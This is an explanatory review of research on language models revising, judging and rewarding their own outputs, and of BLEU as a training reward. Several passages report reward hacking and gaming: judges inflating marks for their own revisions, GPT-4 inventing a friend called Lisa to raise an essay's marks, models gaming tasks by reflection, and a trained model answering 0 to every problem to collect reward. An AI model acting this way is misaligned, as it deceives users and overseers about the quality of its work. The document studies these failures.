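Without help, GPT-5 improved only from 27.5% to 29.1%. Gemini more than doubled its score when given the full checklist, even though it had to work out which items its answer had failed. When the researchers revealed only half of the items, models fixed those and made little progress on the others. The large gains are partly due to the design, since the same checklist guides the revision and determines whether it passes. They show that models can follow stated criteria, but don't establish whether readers would like the results.

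Not all unaided gains were small. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, and Claude Sonnet 4 corrected many of its own mistakes on AIME, a mathematics competition. Models like these also check their work before giving a first answer, which leaves fewer mistakes to correct in a later revision. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer and did not improve.

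Self-Refine was weakest at mathematics in 2023, but newer reasoning models may be weaker at writing. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that extended reasoning improves open-ended writing much less than mathematics, because current models do not reflect on and revise their prose effectively. Its remedy is again training, with a reward for the quality of the reflection.

The newest models have become very good at acting on exact feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set requirements such as an exact word count or a given word in a given position. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining violation, and the models had up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, including drafts that were right the first time. The other 17 models ranged from 17.4% to 92.8%, and when they failed, they had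 often repeated an earlier draft word for word. The program found every fault, so this test does not measure whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 could have found them unaided.

A better written score can help even when no program can check the answer. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write several candidate scoring programs, each with explicit criteria and a rule for combining them. They test the candidates on pairs of answers, where one answer is a copy of the other with a single deliberate fault, such as a missing point or an unsupported claim. The system compares the candidates on the kind of fault each handles worst and keeps the one that does best. It then uses this program to identify one weakness in each draft and request one repair. Unlike Self-Refine on chat replies, the system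 keeps the draft unless the revision scores higher.

The resulting answers, produced without training the model's weights, won 59.0% of comparisons with direct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 57.2% with those from a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement. The method outperformed every other feedback method in the study on all six open-ended benchmarks. Its criteria came partly from written instructions and partly from first comparing the model's answers with a larger model's to discover what good answers contain.

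## Essays revised five times with a model as judge (2024)

In Self-Refine, the model that wrote a chat reply also scored it, so a rising score could mean a better reply or more lenient scoring. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had people score every draft as well. They found that, without any training, a model could keep raising its score while its writing got no better and then got worse. They call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within the model's context, the text it reads during a conversation.

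### The loop and its readers

One model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The starting texts were 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each round, the judge marked the essay out of 10 and suggested changes, and the author saw the marks and suggestions when rewriting it. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

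The marks followed a rubric with four items: style, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and conventions such as grammar and punctuation. The author, the judge and the human readers all had this rubric, so different criteria cannot easily explain a gap between the judge's marks and the readers' marks.

The instructions also required the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author to make real edits instead of copying the last draft.

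Pan and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They let each role read either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 series of drafts per model. They hired 23 readers with a background in the humanities and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three readers marked each essay, and no reader saw two drafts from the same series, so none could reward an essay for having improved.

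### Rising marks, stalled essays

GPT-3.5 and the readers gave the original essays similar marks. GPT-3.5's marks for its own revisions then rose well above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' marks stalled and then fell in the last round. Conventions was the only one of the four items on which both sets of marks kept rising. On the other three, the readers' marks stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds.

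One printed example is a student's essay about leading a choral speaking team. GPT-3.5 also gave a mark for originality, which is not among the rubric's four items:

| Draft | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First revision | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second revision | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third revision | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

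The first revision mostly changed the wording. Where the student had written "I felt a shadow enveloping me", GPT-3.5 wrote that "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me". This replaced an image with a plain statement, yet the mark for details rose by three. The third revision was identical to the second, but the mark for details fell by two, so some of the change in marks across any one series of revisions is noise.

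In an example from GPT-4, the judge asked for more personal stories in an essay about happiness. The author invented a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and four of the five marks rose from 9 to 10, while the fifth, for conventions, was already 10. The rubric doesn't cover whether a personal essay is true, and the human readers could not have known that Lisa was made up, so comparing the judge with people who use the same rubric cannot reveal this kind of fault.

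### The same judge without the conversation

Pan's group also had the model mark each essay without seeing the conversation that produced it. For GPT-3.5, these marks stayed close to the readers' marks. So GPT-3.5, using the same rubric, gave the same essay a higher mark when it had taken part in the revisions.

Neither the rubric nor GPT-3.5's general ability to apply it therefore explains the inflation. General leniency does not explain it either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models differ widely in how severely they mark essays, but a lenient judge would have overrated the original essays too.

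The gap between GPT-3.5 and the readers also depended on how much each role could read:

| | Author reads one earlier round | Author reads three |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge reads one** | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| **Judge reads three** | No significant gap | Largest gap |

A longer history widened the gap only when both roles had it. When one role read three rounds and the other read one, the gap was not significant, even though the roles had more text between them than when both read one. Each setting had only 23 series of drafts, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

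### Are shared blind spots to blame?

Pan and colleagues suggest that the essay's author and its judge make the same errors in applying the rubric because they are the same model with the same history. The revisions then move towards text that both wrongly rate as good.

The ratings from the judge that had not seen the conversation are hard to reconcile with this explanation. That judge was the same model, so it should also have overrated the final essays if they had exploited a fixed flaw in the model's weights. For the explanation to hold, the flaw would have to appear only after the model has read the conversation.

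Another possibility is that the judge gives higher marks when the author follows its feedback. The judge is told that the author will revise the essay according to that feedback, and the conversation shows the revisions. But then the marks should also have been inflated when the judge was shown three rounds and the author one. Neither explanation easily accounts for all four settings.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would give the full history to a judge from a different model family. The gap should shrink if it comes from shared blind spots, but stay about the same if it comes from a general preference for obedience. The second would show the judge the drafts in reverse order to see whether it then prefers the original essay. Pan's group always used one model for both roles and did not try either experiment.

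Later studies have tested parts of the idea:

- *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten leading models often rated an output more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn. The bias was strongest for work they had just produced, and weak or absent for other models' work.
- Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in code, documents and scripts. A review in a new session scored 28.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. A second review in the original session scored 21.7, but a single review there scored 27.1, which was not significantly worse than the new session.
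- Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems and revise any answer that a reviewer rejected. A reviewer from another model family raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. Gemini reviewing itself reached 58%, which could be chance. It was not lenient, since it rejected 35% of its own correct answers, compared with 2% for the other reviewer.

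The first result supports the idea that models favour their own work in context. Tanveer's result suggests that a model can also judge its own work too harshly.

Marks can also become inflated without a long shared history. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran six models through ten rounds of self-refinement. At each step, the models saw only the latest draft or feedback. A graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after refinement. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale and its last ones by 14.6, while the student's marks showed no measurable improvement. GPT-4 found no errors in a translation about "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", although the original was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic.

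Part of this inflation may come from the loop keeping a revision only if the model's own mark went up. When marks are noisy, that rule favours drafts that were marked too high by chance. Pan's loop kept every revision, so this selection rule cannot explain the essay results.

### How this differs from RLHF

RLHF raises an imperfect score by updating the model's weights many times. In the essay loop, the author only reads the judge's marks and advice and writes what should score well, yet five rounds were enough for the score to stop reflecting the essay's quality.

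The judge had also seen the conversation, whereas a reward model for text usually reads only the prompt and the output. An over-optimised policy therefore has to write something that scores well on a first reading. GPT-3.5's essays did not, since the same model gave them about the same marks as people did when it judged them without the conversation. Marking the final draft in a new session would have exposed the problem, whereas rescoring the output with the same reward model would not expose over-optimisation in RLHF.

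The effect also ends with the conversation, because the weights stay the same. But if developers train on a model's judgements of its own answers, the fault can become permanent. In one such experiment, reported in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the judge passed 94% of answers when only 20% were correct.

Saved instructions can also preserve a fault. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi notes that people can read a saved prompt, unlike a model's weights, but may still struggle to predict its effects. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text, so the judge stopped giving ratings and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 happened to be near the average,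 the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the placeholder text.

A refinement loop can also do harm when its score is accurate. Pan and colleagues discuss *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a 2024 study by Alexander Pan, Jones and others that used repeated refinement to make tweets more engaging to simulated users. The tweets also became more toxic. The judge in the essay experiment misjudged the quality it was meant to measure, but an engagement score can measure engagement accurately and still leave out toxicity. A fresh judge of engagement would not detect the toxicity either, so developers have to measure it separately.

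### Newer models

GPT-4's marks were inflated too, but less than GPT-3.5's. The readers' marks lagged behind GPT-4's in the middle rounds and then rose. Two models are too few to establish that stronger ones inflate marks less, though *RLSR* (2025) also reports that policies in training easily fooled small judges but not GPT-4o. But *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and o1-preview could learn to game a task just by reflecting on earlier attempts within the conversation.

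More recent revision loops often improve the work but also inflate its scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Alexander had seven current models write data science projects, revise them twice, and grade their own and each other's work. Unlike Pan's author and judge, the writers started a new session each round. The average score rose from 59% to 76%. Models other than the writer gave the final projects an average of 73%, compared with 65% for projects revised without feedback, so the benefit of feedback extended beyond a single grader's scores.

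Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did. The difference ranged from 37 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku gave most writers high scores and Opus gave everyone low ones. About half of the score changes in the third round were no larger than the variation when the same grader marked the same project again.

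Nobody checked these projects by hand, and a high score did not mean that a project was correct. When Alexander planted seven faults in a good project, one at a time, only simulated data lowered the score substantially. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that review scientific papers. The models often quoted planted wrong numbers in their comments, but five such errors lowered a paper's score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. A loop that keeps whichever draft scores higher would therefore do little to correct them.

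Two other studies put scientific papers through cycles of review and revision:

- Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, used Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor for 984 papers. After ten rounds of cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers scored higher and 22% lower. When the model reviewed unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower, so much of the movement was noise. No people reread the edited papers.
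- Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had DeepSeek models revise papers for GPT-5.5 to review, and the scores rose. People then checked complaints that had disappeared from the second review. Of 174 that rewriting could have fixed, the revisions had dealt with 81. The reviewer had dropped the other 93 even though the problem was still there.

Some results are more encouraging. In *LLM Review* (2026), models revised creative writing after blind feedback from other models, and people's average ratings were almost identical to the judge's. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote an agent's software and selected new versions by their grades. The agents' reward hacking rate fell from 55% to 32% on a type of task the grades did not cover.

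None of these later studies repeated Pan's comparison, in which people marked every draft and the judge's access to the conversation varied, so it is still unclear how much a shared history inflates the marks current models give. Developers can avoid relying on a judge's marks where a program can check the result. In the experiments in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model gave feedback on mathematics and on instructions with checkable requirements, but a program scored the revisions. A second model with related weaknesses could have counted the first model's errors as improvements. No such program exists for an essay's style or depth, so readers have to judge those.

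## Training on self-judged and self-revised answers (2024-2025)

Developers can train a model on its own revised answers, so that its first attempt is closer to the revised version, rather than having it revise at every request. They can also have the model judge its own answers and train it on those judgments instead of human comparisons.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model judge and revise its own answers. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. For example, when a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite it. In the rewrite, the model described hacking as an invasion of privacy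 and advised against it.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for critiquing and revising a model's answers, and a program picked one at random for each revision. The model revised its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times. The researchers then trained a new model to give the revised answers directly, without the critiques. They included answers to ordinary requests in the training data to keep the new model helpful.

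The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Reward models fitted to human comparisons scored later revisions as still more harmless but less helpful. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique.

In the next stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model, rather than a person, chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues used the probability the judging model gave each answer as the training target, so less certain choices had less influence. They combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted a reward model and trained the policy as in RLHF. For harm, people supplied only the principles and a few worked examples.

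Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human judgements of harm. However, the crowdworkers were told to favour reasoned refusals over evasive ones. The people who supplied the earlier judgements had no such instruction and tended to reward evasion, so part of the advantage came from a change in what the researchers wanted. Written principles let the researchers make such a change by editing a sentence instead of collecting new comparisons. The policy could still over-optimise its reward. After too much training, it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

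### One round of self-rewarding

The reward model in Constitutional AI stayed fixed while the policy trained. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the policy as its own judge, so the judge changed with each round of training.

The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written answers with human rankings. They trained the model to imitate 3,200 of the best answers. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of how to score answers. To produce these, a model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and the researchers kept only the scores that agreed with the human rankings.

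Each round of self-judged training then has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, using eight existing ones as examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model marks each answer out of 5 three times, and a program averages the marks.
4. The program pairs the answers with the highest and lowest marks, discarding ties, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

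The researchers wrote the five-point marking scale by hand. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering the question's basic elements. It earns the fourth point if it is clear, comprehensive and well organised, and the fifth if it also shows expert knowledge and closely fits the question.

The wording of the scale made a large difference. Before training on the marking examples, the model ranked pairs of answers the same way people had 65.1% of the time with a five-point scale that added up points, and 26.6% of the time with one that described levels of quality.

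### Better answers, or longer ones?

Yuan and colleagues report three rounds, but the first used only the data from Open Assistant. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 chat prompts:

| Round | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: human seed data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2: 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
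| 3: 6,942 new self-judged pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and again preferred those from later rounds. People often prefer longer answers too, so this does not rule out an effect of length.

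Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from training on marking examples that the researchers had filtered using human rankings. These examples raised its agreement with those rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-judged training added only 3 points. That gain is still notable because those rounds contained no new examples of marking. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a model that follows instructions better also follows marking instructions better.

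Mathematics and reasoning improved less than other subjects, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-judged rounds. This fits the argument in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) that such training cannot add information the model lacks. The training can make good answers more likely when the model is better at recognising them than at writing them. Self-rewarding therefore depends on a judge that can still tell the policy's best answer from its worst after the policy has changed.

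Training also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared successive saved versions of the model being trained to help decide when to stop.

### ARIES: training a model to revise

Self-rewarding chooses between separate attempts at an answer. In *ARIES*, an earlier version of their paper on self-refinement, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) instead had the model revise one answer several times and trained it on the results. They first showed that ordinary preference training did not teach a model to revise well. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.7% for first answers and 12.6% after three revisions. With a statistical correction for length, the rates were 17.9% and 18.3%, so much of the drop may reflect a change in length. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the win rate fell from 16.5% to 12.6%.

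ARIES teaches revision in two stages. The model first learns to turn the rejected answer in a pair into the preferred one, as in PIT, and to write the preferred answer from the prompt alone. Preference training then adds a revision term to the DPO loss:

revision loss = [½ − v(worse → better)]² + [½ + v(better → worse)]²

When the model is given answer a, v(a → b) is β times the logarithm of how much training has multiplied the odds of writing b instead of repeating a. The loss is zero when v is ½ for replacing the worse answer with the better one and −½ for the reverse. With β = 0.1, a value of ½ means that training has multiplied the odds of writing the better answer instead of repeating the worse one by about 148. Unlike the usual comparison loss, this one also penalises values beyond these targets.

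The model then answers new prompts and revises each answer three times. Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of choosing pairs for the next round. A fixed rule labels the first version worse and the last version better, without checking either. The alternative uses a separate reward model to pick the versions with the highest and lowest scores. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

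| Training | First answer | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| Self-rewarding, two rounds | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| DPO on separate samples chosen by the reward model, two rounds | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| ARIES before the loop | 19.1% | 28.8% |
| ARIES with the fixed rule, two rounds | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| ARIES with the reward model, two rounds | 45.0% | 62.3% |

The fixed rule needs no judge, but it relies on the assumption that three revisions usually improve an answer. That would have been a poor assumption for the model trained only with DPO. After the revision training, the rule worked and gave better results than self-rewarding.

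The reward model did much better still, partly because it could discard a bad final revision. In the second round, accuracy on competition mathematics after revision fell from 45.3% to 43.9% with the fixed rule but rose from 47.8% to 50.1% with the reward model. Zeng and colleagues attribute the rule's weaker second round to wrongly labelled pairs. The reward model also added preferences learned from outside data, so its results don't show what a model can achieve by judging itself.

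### Correcting the training data

Each of these loops uses preferences to steer the model. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, instead used comparisons to correct the answers that the model learns to imitate. They had small models write the example answers and make the comparisons for larger models. This simulated tasks that are hard for people to supervise, where both the answers and the comparisons contain mistakes.

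DPO gave little or no improvement over imitation under these conditions. With a weak KL penalty, the policy over-optimised the faulty comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the policy close to a starting model that had already learned mistakes from the examples.

Iterative label refinement avoids this conflict by training a new model in every round:

1. The researchers split the example answers into two halves and train a model on each.
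2. Each model answers the prompts in the half it has not seen, since it may have memorised mistakes from its own half.
3. A judge compares each new answer with the existing one. If the new answer wins, it replaces the old one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the corrected dataset.

The extra procedure did better than DPO in all four simulated settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. When both the examples and the comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and the procedure was unnecessary. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

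Ye and colleagues say that the dataset improves as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. That also requires the new answers to be good enough. Take the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, and let a be the share in which it is the new one. If the judge is right with probability p, the share of correct answers changes by

p × a − (1 − p)(1 − a) = p + a − 1

When the new and old answers are equally likely to be the better one, any judge that does better than chance helps. When the new answer is better only 40% of the time, the judge must be right more than 60% of the time. In the experiments, accepting new answers without comparing them to the old ones made the model worse.

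Ye's group also tested the method with people working under time limits. Workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked about a "random forest", a machine learning method, described a forest missing from maps, and a participant later chose the model's correct explanation to replace that answer. Label refinement again improved the model more than DPO. However, the results most resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the workers probably still found it easy to tell which answer was better.

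A similar loop can correct the reward model's data. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, fitted reward models to 15% of a dataset's human labels. Each reward model then labelled the remaining answers, and the researchers refitted it to its most confident labels. On OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons, this raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 58.0% to 68.4%, compared with 68.6% for one fitted to all the human labels. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average difference from using all the labels was 0.3 points.

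The theory behind this method assumes that the reward model starts with better than 50% accuracy and that most of its confident labels are right. The reward model improved most in the first loop. In the second, adding more of the same easy pairs helped little and sometimes did harm, so Huang and colleagues switched to pairs whose answers were closer in quality.

### More rounds without new human data

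Gains from self-rewarding tend to slow because the rejected answers improve along with the preferred ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and finally 19.7%. Meanwhile, the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so the model learns almost nothing from nearly identical answers.

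The remedy was to keep using the original model's answers as bad examples whenever they scored lowest, and to take good examples from a temporary model trained one step further. The win rate reached 29.4% in two rounds, using about as much computation as four rounds of standard self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from the original model's bad answers. Using a separate 13-billion-parameter judge instead of the model's own scores also improved the results, but a 6-billion-parameter judge gave no clear advantage.

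The judge can also improve more slowly than the policy. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had the model compare its own judgements and trained it on the better and worse ones. It also used a hand-written rule to limit length, which chose the shortest answer as the preferred one when several had similarly high marks. Over four rounds, the average length of answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, while the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. Without training on judgements, the win rate reached 35.5%, with a gain of only 0.6 points in the last round.

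Longer training runs can end in collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a model's own majority vote as the reward. The model solved each mathematics problem 32 times, and every solution with the most common answer earned 1 point. At first, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. On the largest problem set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, so its solutions agreed with each other and earned the reward even when they were wrong.

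*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the same failure. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, a model calculated the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Because all its attempts gave the same answer, it received full reward.

Training can collapse even without a faulty judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models on programming problems and used a program to mark the solutions. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Pass rates also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds. Lin attributes the collapse to the model narrowing around a few patterns that had earned rewards, and found that penalties for moving away from the starting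 model did not prevent it.

Theory does not yet establish how long self-judged training can keep helping. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for a version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, rather than a score on a five-point scale. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what it can from its own data, further training mostly makes it imitate itself. As of October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes when training without labels works as an open question.

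Developers can stop training before the decline if they have an independent measure of quality. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to identify the best stopping point.

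## BLEU, a word-matching formula, as a training reward (2025)

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer that a program could check, but developers can collect one good answer to each request and reward a model for writing something similar. Earlier training on ROUGE had made summaries worse. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU with newer models and better reference answers, and came close to the results of a reward model.

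### How BLEU scores an answer

BLEU measures how many of an output's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a reference answer:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that match the reference, p₂ the share of neighbouring pairs, and so on. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "library" ten times does not help. BP is a brevity penalty that prevents a single matching phrase from getting full marks. It is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference.

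Take the reference from the ROUGE example, "The council rejected the plan to close the library." The false summary, "The council approved the plan to close the library," matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 four-word sequences. Both sentences have nine words, so BP is 1:

BLEU = (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) = 0.66

The true summary, "Councillors voted to keep the library open," shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its score is 0. Programs usually smooth the formula so that one missing match does not make the whole score 0.

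BLEU can also use several references and credit a match with any of them. Suppose the second reference is "The council voted to keep the library open." The true summary now matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, which gives 0.81. It is one word shorter than the reference closer to it in length, so BP is 0.87 and the final score is 0.70. The false summary stays at 0.66, so adding one reference is enough to rank the true summary higher.

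*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using BLEU only with several diverse references and only for tasks where good outputs vary little. It warns that with one reference, even excellent answers to open-ended requests often score near zero.

### Agreement with users' choices

Chang and colleagues first tested whether BLEU predicts what people prefer. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. They had nine other models write reference answers, then checked how often each score was higher for the answer the user had picked:

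| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Length (longer is better) | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's figure for the largest reward model is 75.6% in the introduction but 77.6% in the results section. Both figures remain in the final version Chang and colleagues prepared for the NeurIPS conference. The higher one is more likely to be right, because the results section lists it beside the other measurements. If so, BLEU trails that model by 3.4 points, not 1.4. BLEU's gap to the smaller reward model is about 22 prompts, which could be due to chance because each percentage has a margin of error of roughly three points.

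BLEU's performance depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but one from the tiny Qwen model did worse than choosing the longer answer. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, versus 1.6 times for Claude's. The researchers suspect that so many unmatched phrases outweigh the useful ones.

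Some of the matches reflect quality. In one example, a user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply as a JSON object, a structured data format. Both models answered correctly, but only one used JSON. Its reply scored 8.7 out of 100, and the other model's reply scored 2.7.

On a larger set of 18,219 examples, BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code. It did poorly in mathematics, where two equivalent expressions may share few symbols. The best predictor was the average of BLEU and a reward model's score, after both were put on the same scale. This average agreed with users more often than either score did alone.

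### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang's group took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public dataset called Tulu 3. They chose this mix because BLEU scores had agreed well with people's judgments on writing tasks. The dataset already had an answer to each prompt. People had written 45.2% of the answers, and models such as ChatGPT the rest.

The researchers ran each untrained model on all the prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass through those prompts, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. GRPO takes the differences in score within each group of eight answers and divides them by the group's spread. This suits BLEU because two answers that score 0.10 and 0.18 have the same effect as two that score 0.50 and 0.90.

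These are the averages over four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, imitation of the 50,000 answers) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

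BLEU improved the larger Qwen model nearly as much as the reward model did. It did worse than the reward model on the smaller Qwen model and slightly better on Llama. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from the score and not just from the extra training.

The third row shows the results of training the models to imitate the same references for as many steps as GRPO took. Both Qwen models did better than with BLEU, and Llama did about equally well. The comparison is not perfectly fair even with equal steps, because the two methods work so differently. But it suggests that most of the benefit came from the references, and that BLEU was one of several ways to make use of them.

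The choice of prompts also affected the results. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 when trained on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on randomly chosen ones, and 33.4 on the easiest, slightly below the untrained model. Selecting prompts by BLEU did not put the reward model at a disadvantage on this Qwen model, which scored 45.8 when trained on the prompts that the reward model itself had rated hardest.

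Combining the two scores predicted people's choices best but did not help in training. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, the combination reached 43.9, against 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. These gaps are small, but they fit RewardBench's finding that predicting preferences better does not reliably produce a better policy.

A fast version of BLEU scores an answer in under a thousandth of a second, about a fiftieth of the time the reward model takes. This shortens training only slightly, because generating the answers takes most of the time. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, timed whole training steps and found that using a reward model took only about 8% longer than using BLEU. BLEU saves more work by removing the need to collect comparisons and train a reward model.

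### Human judges and factual claims

Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen the outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equally good models would score above 50%. The second judge preferred the reward-model version's answer in the other 47.5%. The judges also agreed only modestly with each other, so the test is stronger evidence against a large difference in quality than it is for equal quality.

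Before the comparison, the researchers removed stock openings, which would have revealed which model wrote each answer. The model trained with BLEU began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the one trained with the reward model began 35% with "Sure!". Fewer than 1% of the references contain "Certainly!", so BLEU probably did not reward the word directly. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency that Qwen already had.

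They also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a system that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with whether the answer contains enough supported claims. The BLEU version scored higher on questions about history (54.2 against 50.5) and on requests for long factual answers (89.0 against 87.0). The two scored about the same on questions about recent facts (60.5 and 60.7).

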